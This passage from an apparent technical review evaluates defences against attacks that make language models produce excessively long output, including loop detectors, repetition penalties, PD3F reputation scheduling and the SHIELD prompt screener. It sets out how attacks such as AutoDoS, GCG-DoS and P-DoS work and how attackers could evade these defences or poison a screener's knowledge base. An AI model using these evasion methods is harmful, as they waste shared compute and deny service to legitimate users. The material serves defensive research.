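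Starting the detector only at 400 tokens somewhat reduces wrongful stops. If one in 1,000 of *all* requests loops, and only 22 percent of the ordinary ones reach 400 tokens, the detector wrongly stops about 570 requests out of 100,000. Real loops then make up about 13 percent of the stops. These figures assume replies as short as those in ShareGPT, but reasoning models write much longer ones.

The detector may raise false alarms on more than 2.59 percent of legitimate replies, because Yu and colleagues do not say whether they measured that rate per check or per reply. The detector runs after every token from 400 onwards, so a legitimate reply of 1,000 tokens has to pass about 600 checks. These checks are far from independent, because each one covers nearly the same text as the last, but the chance of at least one false alarm in a long reply is still at least as high as the chance at any single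 check.

With a cap of 2,000 tokens, this detector can save at most 80 percent of the output, by stopping a loop at 400 tokens. It saves less if the loop starts late or the classifier takes longer to recognise it. The average saving over all loops, including those it misses, is at most 66 percent, and at most 40 percent on Llama2-13B. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, the maximum for a caught loop rises to 90 percent.

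The detector's value depends mostly on how common loops are. The estimates below assume that ordinary checked replies average 700 tokens. If 0.1 percent of checked requests loop, the detector saves about 0.2 percent of all tokens, far too little to justify cutting off 2.6 percent of legitimate replies. If an attack raises that share to 10 percent, the detector saves up to 16 percent of all tokens, and 78 percent of the requests it stops are real loops. An operator could therefore leave the detector off until output lengths start to rise.

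### Detectors for reasoning models

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems in long arithmetic and recursive puzzles. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open reasoning model, looped on 62 percent of them at a standard sampling setting. It looped on about 7 percent of 30 problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Commercial models accessed through their providers' interfaces looped on roughly 5 to 23 percent of LoopBench and almost never on the competition problems.

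In *Word Salad Chopper*, Xie, Zhong and colleagues (2025) built a detector for reasoning models. They split the reasoning into chunks at each blank line, used a separate language model to measure how similar in meaning each chunk was to earlier ones, and counted it as repetitive if the similarity passed a threshold of 0.99. Repetitive chunks made up more than 55 percent of the tokens that three small DeepSeek models wrote on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

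Comparing every chunk with all earlier ones is too slow during generation, so Xie and colleagues applied a single-layer classifier to the model's hidden state (the list of numbers it computes internally for each token) at the blank line after each chunk. They found that this state differs depending on whether the model is stuck in a loop. They trained one classifier for each model on 1,000 reasoning traces, labelling everything after the start of sustained repetition as stuck. The system acts after two consecutive flagged chunks, or five if the chunks are very short. It cuts off the repetitive part, adds a sentence that prompts the model to find a clearer solution, and allows a fixed number of further tokens, usually 4,000.

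These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Temperature 0 means greedy decoding, and GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems:

| Test | Temperature | Average tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0 | 758 → 567 | 90.0% → 90.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0 | 12,974 → 6,027 | 45.0% → 42.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.6 | 565 → 545 | 89.8% → 90.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.6 | 6,201 → 5,345 | 43.4% → 43.4% |

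The large savings came from greedy decoding, where loops are most common. At temperature 0.6, a more usual setting for these models, the savings shrank to 3 and 14 percent. On a related Llama model, they were between 1 and 7 percent. The drop in accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was five questions out of 198, which could be chance.

Restarting the model after cutting off its output seems to keep false alarms from reducing accuracy. When Xie and colleagues cut off outputs at temperature 0.6 without restarting, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.8 to 78.2 percent. With restarting, it was about 90 percent. So on at least one question in nine, the detector had cut off an output that would have ended in the right answer. Some of those outputs probably contained repetition that the model would have escaped by itself. On competition mathematics at the same temperature, only 14 percent of the chunks after the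 start of sustained repetition were themselves repetitive, compared with 82 percent under greedy decoding.

The extra delay is small. One classifier check takes about 5 milliseconds, and a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 39 for each token. With a check roughly every 32 tokens, Xie and colleagues estimate a slowdown of 0.4 percent, or almost none if the check runs while the model produces its next token. They did not time the complete system. (Their single layer took 14 times as long as RecurrentDetector's three, so timings of this kind probably reflect the software more than the method.)

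The classifier's accuracy also varied between models. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B it was mostly around 90 percent, though it fell to 78 percent on the competition problems at temperature 0.6. It averaged about 83 percent on Qwen3-8B, a newer model for which Xie and colleagues trained a separate classifier. They report that some outputs loop again after the restart and use up the extra tokens, but this still takes far fewer tokens than running to the original cap of 32,000.

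Duan and colleagues tried to raise the alarm *before* the text repeats. They had noticed that models often circle around the same idea in different words for a while before they begin to repeat sentences. Their detector gives each sentence a score xᵢ, calculated from the hidden state, and adds up the excess over a normal level r:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The alarm sounds when S stays above a threshold h for several sentences in a row. For example, if r = 0.2, h = 0.7 and the required run is two sentences, scores of 0.1, 0.9, −0.3, 0.8 and 1.0 give S values of 0, 0.7, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.6, and the alarm sounds at the fifth sentence. The high score at the second sentence does not trigger the alarm because S only reaches the threshold and then falls.

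Across eight reasoning models, this method predicted 64 to 76 percent of loops, on average between 1,300 and 1,900 tokens before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24 to 34 percent of normal outputs. That rate is about ten times RecurrentDetector's, though Duan and colleagues describe it as low. Even if one in ten outputs looped, about three in four alarms would be false for the model with the lowest false alarm rate. An alarm that early could at most justify prompting the model to finish or checking it more closely from then on, but not stopping the output.

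Recognising a loop that has already begun is much easier. The same kind of classifier told looping passages from normal ones with more than 99 percent accuracy. But exact-block detection takes little compute, so a hidden-state detector is mainly useful for repetition that exact matching misses, such as the same failed argument in slightly different words. An attack that deliberately varies its wording is harder still to detect. None of these detectors addresses reasoning that is too long but doesn't loop.

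### Repetition that belongs in the answer

Tables, code and song lyrics repeat for good reasons, and some detectors would flag them almost at once. A table row with seven zeros separated by commas contains the three-token run "0 , 0" six times, enough to trigger the filter from *LingoLoop Attack*. With one more comma, the row is 14 tokens long and contains three evenly spaced, overlapping copies of the same ten tokens, which also triggers the stricter rule of Hiraoka and Inui.

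A chorus is easier to handle when verses separate its repeats. An exact-block detector would not flag it, because it only detects copies that directly follow one another, but an n-gram counter would count every appearance. If a song ends with the same line sung eight times, however, the ending is indistinguishable from a loop until it stops.

Real loops are most common in output where legitimate repetition is also common. Chen and Wang compared ordinary prose with structured output, such as lists and data records, under default settings. Qwen3-4B looped in none of its prose outputs and 21 percent of its structured ones. Llama-3.1-8B looped in 7 percent of its prose outputs and 16 percent of its structured ones. An operator who switches the detector off for structured output to avoid false alarms therefore loses much of its benefit.

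The tests provide little evidence of how often detectors mistake legitimate repetition for a loop. Yu and colleagues took their harmless outputs from ShareGPT and from failed random strings, and they report no separate false positive rate for tables, code or lyrics. In an example from Xie and colleagues, a model was solving a mathematics problem by testing k = 1, k = 2 and so on, and the detector cut it off after k = 14. They present this as a success against endless enumeration, but checking every case is a valid method when the list of cases is finite, and each step naturally resembles the last.

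The known structure of code helps in detecting repetition. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025) describes DeRep, a set of rules for detecting repeated characters, then repeated statements, then repeated blocks of code. DeRep removes the surplus copies from the generated code, so a false alarm deletes some lines of code rather than the rest of the answer.

Duan and colleagues counted repeating digits as a loop only after 500 tokens of repetition, reasoning that no problem in LoopBench needs more than 500 digits. Yet one of their sample problems asks for 700 decimal digits of the square root of 99,980,001, which is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model writes one digit per token, the rule would count that answer as a loop. They left numerical loops out of their early-warning system because calculation often requires repetition.

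The simplest remedy is to wait for more repetition, which is more practical when the token cap is high. Waiting for 500 repeated tokens uses 25 percent of a 2,000-token cap but less than 2 percent of a 32,000-token one. A long wait therefore suits long reasoning, but not a speech recogniser whose normal transcripts have about 20 tokens. A limit tied to the length of the recording would stop the recogniser's output long before 500 tokens had repeated.

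## Changing the decoder: repetition penalties and forced endings

A modified decoder makes repetition less likely or the end token more likely at every step, without having to detect whether the output is a loop. Generation otherwise continues. This avoids the risk that a detector abruptly cuts off a good answer, but the change also applies to every legitimate request.

### Four rules against repetition

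At each step, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score s(v), which can be positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(s(v)/T) / Σᵤ exp(s(u)/T)

where T is the temperature. Four common rules change the scores before this calculation.

The repetition penalty weakens every token that has already appeared. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *RAP*, write it as dividing the token's score by a number θ greater than 1. Dividing a negative score brings it closer to zero, which would reward repetition, so the usual software multiplies negative scores instead:

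s′(v) = s(v)/θ if s(v) is positive, and s(v) × θ if it is negative

A token that has appeared once gets the same penalty as one that has appeared 500 times. Setting θ to 1 turns the penalty off. *LZ Penalty* (2025), which proposes an alternative, gives 1.2 as a standard value.

Frequency and presence penalties subtract from the score. If c(v) is the number of times that v has appeared in the output, then

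s′(v) = s(v) − α × c(v) − β × [c(v) > 0]

where the bracket equals 1 if v has appeared at all and 0 if it hasn't. The frequency penalty α grows with each use of the token, while the presence penalty β applies once and stays the same.

The fourth rule bans repeated n-grams. If adding v to the last n − 1 tokens would form an n-gram that the output already contains, the rule sets s′(v) to minus infinity, so v cannot be the next token.

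Adding 10 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but changes the effect of the repetition penalty. With θ = 1.2, a token with a score of 6 loses 1 point and a token with a score of 18 loses 3. The same setting can therefore be mild for one model and harsh for another.

Some software also applies the repetition penalty to tokens that appear in the prompt. In many chat formats, the token that ends an answer also marks the end of each earlier turn, so the prompt already contains it. The penalty then makes the model less likely to stop.

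### When a penalty breaks a loop

Suppose a model is writing "ha ha ha" and has three candidates for the next token: another "ha", the new word "oh", and the end token. The invented scores below are for one moment early in the loop and one later, when repetition has doubled the score of "ha".

| | "ha" | "oh" | End token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early: score | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Early: probability | 63% | 28% | 9% |
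| Early: score with θ = 1.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Early: probability with θ = 1.2 | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Late: score | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Late: score with θ = 1.2 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| Late: probability with θ = 1.2 | 98.9% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Early on, the penalty puts "oh" ahead, and greedy decoding leaves the loop. Later, the same penalty has little effect, because θ would have to exceed 12/5.2, or about 2.3, to put "oh" ahead. The strongest setting that *LZ Penalty* tried was 1.5.

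Even the early escape may not last. Once "oh" has appeared, the penalty applies to it too and lowers its score to about 4.3. If the model's own scores stay the same, "ha" again has the highest score, at 5.0. The rule helps only tokens that the output hasn't used yet, and a presence penalty has the same limit.

A frequency penalty grows each time a token is repeated. In the late case "ha" leads by 6.8 points, so with α = 0.5 the penalty exceeds that lead after 14 copies. If the lead stops growing, as the ceiling that Xu and colleagues found suggests, the penalty will eventually exceed it. But the penalty also accumulates in ordinary text. If "the" makes up 5 percent of a 4,000-token answer, it appears 200 times and loses 100 points by the end, which makes it practically unusable. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces that loss to 2 points, but the loop then breaks only after more than 680 copies. For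 a repeated block of 20 tokens, that is over 13,600 tokens of output.

The n-gram ban works no matter how confident the model is. If a block of p tokens repeats exactly, the ban stops it after at most p + n − 1 tokens, counting the first copy. A drawback is that with n = 3, a name made of three tokens can appear only once in an answer. The ban doesn't make the model finish, either. The model can switch to a reworded copy, and there are so many possible n-grams that the output can reach any realistic token cap without repeating one.

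Penalties are largely untested against deliberate attacks. Yu and colleagues found loops in Llama2-7B-chat after an average of about 390 random eight-token prompts, with temperature at 0 and all other settings at their defaults. The usual defaults are 1 for the repetition penalty and 0 for the frequency penalty, which turn both off, so the result shows how easily the model loops without penalties and is not evidence that penalties fail.

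### What penalties cost on ordinary tasks

Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off on twelve open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They tested nine on question answering, with θ between 1.0 and 1.3, and three on translating Chinese novels into English, with θ between 1.0 and 1.1. They ran all twelve at temperature 0.

They first calculate a repetition ratio RR, the share of the text that consists of repeats, not counting the first copy. They then reduce the model's normal task score P accordingly:

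RAP = P × (1 − RR)³

In their example, a model correctly names both currencies of Panama but then repeats one of them and adds a row of dots. Its answer is 100 percent accurate and 37.3 percent repetition, so its RAP score is only 24.6 percent. An operator can choose the θ that gives the highest RAP score rather than the highest accuracy.

The right setting can remove most repetition with only a small drop in task score. For Phi-3-mini on questions from web searches, raising θ from 1.0 to 1.1 cut the repetition ratio from about 6 percent to less than 0.1 percent and lowered the task score by 1.1 percent. For Llama-3-8B, the setting with the best RAP score cut repetition by 93 percent on one set of questions and 74 percent on another, lowering the task score by 3.7 percent on both.

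No single value of θ suited every model. With one kind of prompt, Phi-3-mini's performance dropped sharply above θ = 1.14, while Llama-3-8B's improved as θ rose. Using each model's own chat format consistently reduced repetition in question answering, but not in translation.

The averages in this study also hide the cases that add the most computation. One Gemma model repeated itself in only 3.8 percent of its answers, yet the repeats made up 91.5 percent of its text. A Llama model repeated itself in 30 percent of its answers, but the repeats made up only 1.3 percent of its text. The Gemma figures appear to come from a run with θ already tuned, so a few answers ran very long even at the best available setting.

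The tasks also suited repetition penalties, because a short answer or a translated sentence seldom has to reuse many words, whereas code does so constantly. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (2025) reports that the repetition penalty reduced repetition somewhat but lowered the code's quality. A program has to reuse its variable names, and a penalty on used tokens pushes the model towards names it never defined.

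In the model card for Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025, Alibaba suggests a presence penalty between 0 and 2 to reduce endless repetition, but notes that high values can cause the model to mix languages and perform slightly worse.

### PD3F: scoring users by what their requests consume

Penalties apply to every request alike. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each user a reputation based on the resources their earlier requests consumed. Users with poor reputations wait longer and get shorter answers. The slides for *ThinkTrap*, an attack that needs only one crafted prompt, call for "resource-aware scheduling" of this kind.

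For each finished request, PD3F records the running time, the peak memory and peak utilisation of the graphics processor, and the lengths of the input and the output. It compares them with the averages for past legitimate requests in two ways:

- The consumption index combines running time, processor utilisation and output length. It squares the three values, adds them, takes the square root, and divides the result by the same quantity for the average request.
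- The tendency index measures how closely the request's pattern of running time, memory, input length and output length matches the average pattern. It is a correlation, with a maximum of 1.

Suppose the average request takes 7 seconds at 90 percent utilisation and produces 200 tokens, while an attack takes 140 seconds at 95 percent and produces 4,096. The consumption index is about 4,099/219, or 18.7. The published equations don't rescale the three measurements, so output length dominates the index.

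PD3F sets the normal range of each index from the middle half of past legitimate requests. If Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles, the range runs from Q₁ − λ(Q₃ − Q₁) to Q₃ + λ(Q₃ − Q₁), where λ sets the tolerance. Each user's reputation S then changes according to the result, with γ as the basic step:

| Result | Change in reputation |
|---|---|
| Both indices normal | Rises by γ divided by the consumption index |
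| One index normal | Falls by γ |
| Both indices outside their limits | Falls by γ times the consumption index |
| User has waited a long time | Rises by up to γ, but not above the starting value |

Each user has a separate queue, and in each round the system serves the users with the highest reputations. The attack in the example lowers its sender's reputation by 18.7γ, which takes at least 19 rounds of waiting to recover.

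The second stage limits the length of the answer. A user with reputation S and starting reputation S₀ gets a limit of

L = Lₘᵢₙ + (S/S₀) × (Lₘₐₓ − Lₘᵢₙ)

where Lₘₐₓ is the system's token cap and Lₘᵢₙ is twice the average length of a legitimate answer, or the cap itself if that is lower. With an average of 200 tokens and a cap of 4,096, a user at half the starting reputation gets 2,248 tokens, and a user at zero gets 400.

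PD3F can calculate the indices only after a request has finished, because they depend on the total running time and output length. A new user starts with S = S₀, which sets the limit to the full cap. By these equations, an attacker's first request always runs at full length, and anyone who can keep opening accounts gets a full-length request from each.

### Raising the end token's score

PD3F doesn't cut an answer off at L tokens. It starts raising the end token's score there, so that the model stops soon afterwards. At m tokens past the limit, the published formula gives the end token the score

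s′(end) = (ηd − d/m) × (s(end) + γk)

Here d is the average lead of the top-scoring token over the end token so far, k is the number of times the most frequent token has appeared since the limit, and η controls how strongly the method intervenes.

Suppose a model is repeating a block of four different tokens. Its top score is 24 and its end token's score is 4, so d = 20. Let η = 1/8 and γ = 1. At 16 tokens past the limit, the most frequent token has appeared four times (k = 4), and the end token's score is (2.5 − 1.25) × (4 + 4) = 10. At 33 tokens past the limit, k = 9 and the end token's score is about 24.6. This is now the highest score, so greedy decoding picks the end token and stops.

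The method works even when the output doesn't loop, because every text has a most frequent token whose count keeps rising. If that token makes up 5 percent of a varied answer, the same settings end the answer between 120 and 140 tokens past the limit. PD3F can therefore shorten overlong output that has no loops, which the penalties and loop detectors don't affect. It can also cut short a legitimate long report requested by a user whose reputation has fallen.

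In the printed formula, the first bracket is negative until m reaches 8, so a positive end score turns negative and the model can hardly stop. A negative end score can turn positive, which makes stopping more likely. Like the repetition penalty, the formula depends on whether a score is above or below zero, a distinction that has no special meaning in the model's scores. The paper's plots for Llama-3.1-8B do show the intended behaviour, with the end token's score climbing near a limit of 1,000 or 1,500 tokens and the output ending around there, so the program may differ from the printed formula.

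### How PD3F performed

Zhang and colleagues tested three attacks. AutoDoS, which several of them had presented in *Crabs* (2025), uses fluent prompts and needs no access to the model's weights. *Crabs* reports that AutoDoS increased delay more than 250-fold. GCG-DoS uses optimised strings that look like gibberish, and P-DoS tampers with the data used in the model's final training. They tested the attacks on two sizes of Llama-3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral-7B, and three sizes of Qwen2.5. (The set-up description lists a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, but the results tables list one with 14 billion.) In the main experiment, ten ordinary users and two attackers shared a server that handled one request at a time, with a cap of 4,096 tokens.

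PD3F recognised an average of 98 percent of AutoDoS attacks and almost 100 percent of the other two types. Its lowest recall was 90 percent, for AutoDoS on the larger Llama, though another table implies that it missed no attacks there.

The paper also reports a very low "FPR", by which it means the share of flagged requests that were legitimate, not the usual share of legitimate requests that were flagged. Its highest value was 6.6 percent, on Mistral-7B. If one request in six was an attack, matching the share of users who were attackers, this corresponds to an ordinary false positive rate of about 1.4 percent. At that rate, with one attack in 1,000 requests, about 14 of every 15 flags would be false. False flags do less harm here than with a loop detector, because the user keeps the current answer and loses only priority and some length in later ones.

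The requests were also easy to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a legitimate request for a long text could score high on both indices, but no such request occurred in their experiments.

Counting everyone's requests, PD3F completed between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many per second under attack as a first-come-first-served queue. The headline gain of up to 500 percent counts only ordinary users' requests, under AutoDoS. Part of that gain comes from using the single queue as a weak baseline, since each attack delays everyone behind it. Compared with round-robin scheduling, which gives each user a turn, the gain was about 200 percent.

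To separate the two stages, Zhang and colleagues replaced PD3F's scheduling with round-robin and measured how many ordinary requests the system completed per second:

| Attack | Llama 8B: PD3F | Llama 8B: round-robin | Llama 70B: PD3F | Llama 70B: round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 1.71 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| GCG-DoS | 2.92 | 2.19 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| P-DoS | 3.67 | 2.60 | 0.41 | 0.30 |

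Compared with runs where the second stage was switched off, using it cut total processing time by 57 to 62 percent on the smaller Llama and by 26 to 72 percent on the larger one. Both stages contribute, but they don't restore normal service. With PD3F on and no attack, the smaller Llama completed 8.54 ordinary requests per second, and AutoDoS still cut that rate by 80 percent.

PD3F's effect on speed is less clear when there is no attack. It was faster than the first-come-first-served queue on four of the six models and 5 percent slower on Mistral-7B. On the larger Llama, throughput fell from 0.63 to 0.38 requests per second. However, these measurements are noisy. Without an attack, the order of requests should hardly affect the total time, yet round-robin was 32 percent faster than first-come-first-served on the smaller Llama. With PD3F, the larger Llama's throughput was also slightly higher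 under two of the attacks than without one, which suggests that 0.38 is too low. The paper gives no waiting times for individual users. Calculating the indices and sorting the queue took less than a hundredth of a second per round, while generation took at least 7 seconds.

To check normal answers, Zhang and colleagues gave three models 100 questions from each of three standard tests. These are the percentages of correct answers without and with PD3F:

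| Test | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 72 → 90 | 50 → 50 | 91 → 95 |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 60 → 75 | 85 → 78 | 68 → 59 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 55 → 51 | 53 → 48 | 71 → 66 |

They attribute the differences to sampling and conclude that PD3F doesn't reduce accuracy. But it isn't obvious how a defence that only reorders and shortens answers could raise a score by 18 points, and results that vary this much can't rule out a loss of several points. All three models did worse on MMLU, although a fall of 14 correct answers out of 300 could be chance. The questions also need only short answers, so the length limit would rarely have applied. A better test would have users with lowered reputations request long essays or programs.

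### Ending reasoning once the model is confident

A reasoning model often finds the answer long before it stops, so some methods check its confidence along the way and end the reasoning early if confidence is high enough. Typically, the system pauses at a natural break, has the model write a trial answer, and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of that answer's tokens. With a threshold of 0.95, a three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98 passes because their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 0.98. The system then ends the reasoning and keeps the answer. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, the mean is 0.72 and the model continues reasoning.

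Stopping a model's reasoning once it is confident limits needless reasoning even when the output doesn't repeat itself. The main risk for legitimate users is that the model can be confident and wrong, and stopping it then prevents it from correcting itself.

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues describe related methods that set a token budget in the prompt, match the effort to the difficulty of the question, or use step-by-step reasoning about images only when the model is uncertain. They conclude that most of these methods are designed to save computation on ordinary questions, and that they reduce the effect of attacks only indirectly. That includes methods that stop once the model is sufficiently certain, and Xie and colleagues' *Word Salad Chopper*.

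The PD3F experiments included two methods for controlling the length of reasoning. Difficulty-Adaptive Self-Consistency uses less computation on easier questions, and the other method, which the paper calls SQ-VAE, guides the reasoning with special planning tokens. Neither ends the reasoning on the basis of a trial answer. Both failed against P-DoS, and against AutoDoS and GCG-DoS they worked on some models but not on others. For example, SQ-VAE's reported effectiveness against AutoDoS was 100 percent on the smaller Llama but 40 percent on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

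An attacker can also defeat a confidence check by choosing a problem on which the model never becomes confident. The reasoning then runs to its cap, and the trial answers used for the checks add to the output. If each trial answer takes 20 tokens and the system generates one every 200 tokens, the attack produces 10 percent more output than it would without the defence. The check also doesn't stop long output outside the reasoning, such as an endless list in the final answer.

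## Screening text prompts before generation

A language model processes the whole prompt in parallel, which is quick, and spends most of its time and energy generating the answer. A filter that runs before generation can reject an attack with little computation or rewrite it into something harmless. Loop detectors and modified decoders act only after generation has started.

A prompt doesn't show how long its answer will be. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) reports average output lengths for Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model. Simple factual questions took about 1,400 tokens, AutoDoS attack prompts took 5,500, and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools, took 12,700. The AIME problems are only a few lines long, but they legitimately need long answers. A filter that rejected prompts based on expected answer length would reject them before it rejected the attacks.

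### Perplexity filters

The simplest filters check whether a prompt looks like language at all. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of t tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁))

which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the tokens' probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. Four tokens of gibberish might have probabilities of 0.001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.0001, which gives about 3,200. A filter with a threshold of 100 accepts the first text and rejects the second.

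Because perplexity is an average, a long prompt can hide a short piece of gibberish. Five tokens with a perplexity of 10,000 raise the perplexity of a 200-token prompt from 10 to only about 12. If the filter checks ten tokens at a time, the highest window perplexity is at least 316. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes this windowed filter but warns that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity and may cause false alarms. In its tests on instructions hidden in text that Gemini reads, perplexity filtering worked very well on unreadable attacks and poorly on readable ones.

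Efficiency attacks show a similar pattern. Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks*, calculated perplexity per character and chose thresholds that flagged about 1 or 5 percent of 735 real user prompts. They applied the filter to prompts that had made various models write at least 20,000 tokens. For comparison, they tried Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content.

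| Prompts | Flagged, 1% threshold | Flagged, 5% threshold | Flagged by Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Unreadable attacks | 100% | 100% | 20.4% |
| More fluent attacks | 67.9% | 94.2% | 16.4% |

Llama Guard 3 caught few of the attacks, presumably because their content is not harmful. The perplexity filter caught 94 percent of the "more fluent" prompts, but these still contained invented product names and sentences that broke off halfway. Well-written attack prompts, such as NaturalSloth's, should be harder for it to detect. If one request in 1,000 is an attack like those tested, the filter rejects about 53 legitimate requests for every attack it stops at the 5 percent threshold, and about 15 at the 1 percent threshold.

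The attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) comes through the tools that an agent calls, and its text stays within the perplexity range of legitimate tool descriptions. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) also considers perplexity filters ineffective against plain-text attacks. It recommends tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens, which is similar to PD3F's reputation scores.

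### How SHIELD screens a prompt

Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, combine a store of known attacks with a language model that judges new prompts. A prompt passes through three stages, and any of them can reject it:

1. **Similarity retrieval.** An embedding model turns the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. SHIELD compares this list with those of stored attack prompts and rejects the prompt if the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, exceeds 0.6.
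2. **Pattern matching.** SHIELD searches the prompt for exact fragments of known attacks, using the stored examples that the first stage retrieved.
3. **Reasoning.** The open model gpt-oss-20b receives the prompt, the retrieved examples and a set of instructions, and answers "malicious" or "benign".

Two further agents run when an attack gets through and the target model produces excessive output. The first updates the knowledge base. It tests parts of the prompt on a separate copy of the target model until it finds the smallest part that causes the long output, then stores that part. If the attack doesn't match any known type, the agent also writes a description of the new type.

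A new description triggers the second agent, which rewrites the instructions for the third stage. It generates several candidate instructions, scores each on labelled prompts, and selects some at random, favouring those with high scores. A language model then writes new candidates based on the selected ones, and the cycle repeats until the scores stop improving or it reaches a limit. Neither agent retrains a model.

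### SHIELD's scores and false positives

The attack prompts in the tests were fluent text from AutoDoS, gibberish from GCG-DoS and RL-GOAL, and prompts from EOGen that mix fluent text with gibberish. The legitimate prompts came from five public test sets covering school arithmetic, everyday reasoning, academic subjects, programming and graduate-level science. The baselines were a perplexity filter and a "harm filter", a language model that judges the prompt without seeing stored examples.

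The results are F1 scores. If P is the share of flagged prompts that really are attacks and R is the recall, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). These are the scores, in percent, with Llama 2 as the target model:

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

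SHIELD's advantage over the perplexity filter comes almost entirely from AutoDoS. The perplexity filter did slightly better on EOGen, although Sivaroopan and colleagues write that SHIELD consistently achieves the highest scores. SHIELD's knowledge base started with 15 sample prompts from each attack, so its scores, including the perfect one on AutoDoS, measure how well it recognises new examples of familiar attacks.

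Sivaroopan and colleagues don't report the size of the test sets or the overall false positive rate, which can't be calculated from F1 scores alone. If the EOGen test had equal numbers of attacks and legitimate prompts, an F1 score of 95.3 would be consistent with any false positive rate from 0 to about 10 percent. They chose the 0.6 threshold so that the first stage had no false positives on a validation set of 100 prompts. But even if all 100 had been legitimate, the first stage's actual false positive rate could still be around 3 percent, and the other two stages can also produce false positives.

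The legitimate prompts were also easy cases, because most need only short answers. For AutoDoS, SHIELD's optimiser produced instructions to flag prompts that request about seven or more responses and emphasise detailed explanations. A teacher's request for ten exercises with worked solutions fits that description. The retrieved examples may prevent some of these false positives. In one published case, the harm filter rejected an ordinary counting problem that mentioned a "detailed solution", while SHIELD accepted it, but a single case can't show how often this happens.

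### Does it heal itself?

SHIELD repairs itself only after an attack has succeeded. In the first of two case studies, it covers two types of gibberish attack when it receives its first AutoDoS prompt. All three stages let the prompt through, and the target model runs far too long. The agents then add a description and rewrite the instructions, and the third stage rejects the next AutoDoS prompt despite its different wording.

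In the second case study, someone hides a short piece of gibberish in a long, ordinary prompt. SHIELD already has information on this type of attack but misses the prompt at all three stages. It then stores the fragment, and pattern matching catches the next prompt that contains it. The similarity search still fails because the ordinary text dominates the prompt's meaning. An attacker who found a slightly different fragment that also worked would probably get past the first two stages again, and might get past the third, which missed the original prompt.

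The repairs have some measured support. Rewriting the instructions raised the F1 score on EOGen by about 30 percentage points, and adding each agent improved the score on all attacks combined. However, Sivaroopan and colleagues don't report how many attacks of a new type get through before SHIELD reliably stops them.

The repairs could also take a lot of computation. Suppose the first agent divides a prompt into 64 pieces and finds the harmful one by repeated halving. That takes six rounds, and with a cap of 4,096 tokens per round, it could generate up to about 25,000 tokens on top of the original attack. For a new type of attack, testing ten candidate instructions on 100 prompts takes 1,000 judgements, or about 27 minutes if they run one at a time and each takes 1.6 seconds. An attacker could therefore waste more computation by repeatedly sending new variants that trigger repairs.

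An attacker might also pollute the knowledge base so that SHIELD rejects legitimate requests, a possibility Sivaroopan and colleagues did not test. The agent offers some protection because it looks for text that causes excessive output by itself, so it shouldn't store a common phrase such as "please explain". But it might store a request for a detailed outline of a 50-chapter novel. The first stage could then reject similar requests from real authors, and the third stage would treat the stored request as an example of an attack.

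Attacks on other systems with knowledge bases make a similar attack on SHIELD's plausible. Xu and Parhi (2025), in *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models*, describe PoisonedRAG, which plants text in a knowledge base so that a model retrieves it and gives the attacker's chosen answer. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) uses planted text to trigger a model's safeguards so that it refuses legitimate questions. This attack succeeded about 95 percent of the time in one setting. In both cases the attacker could add text to the knowledge base directly, whereas an attacker targeting SHIELD would have to get the text past the updating agent.

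Xu and Parhi also describe a countermeasure, TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved texts to filter out malicious ones and then checks the rest against the model's own knowledge. The second step would help SHIELD less, since a model can't tell from general knowledge whether a stored prompt was an attack. An operator could instead test each new entry against a sample of legitimate prompts and reject the entry if it would block any of them.

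### Predicting the length of the answer

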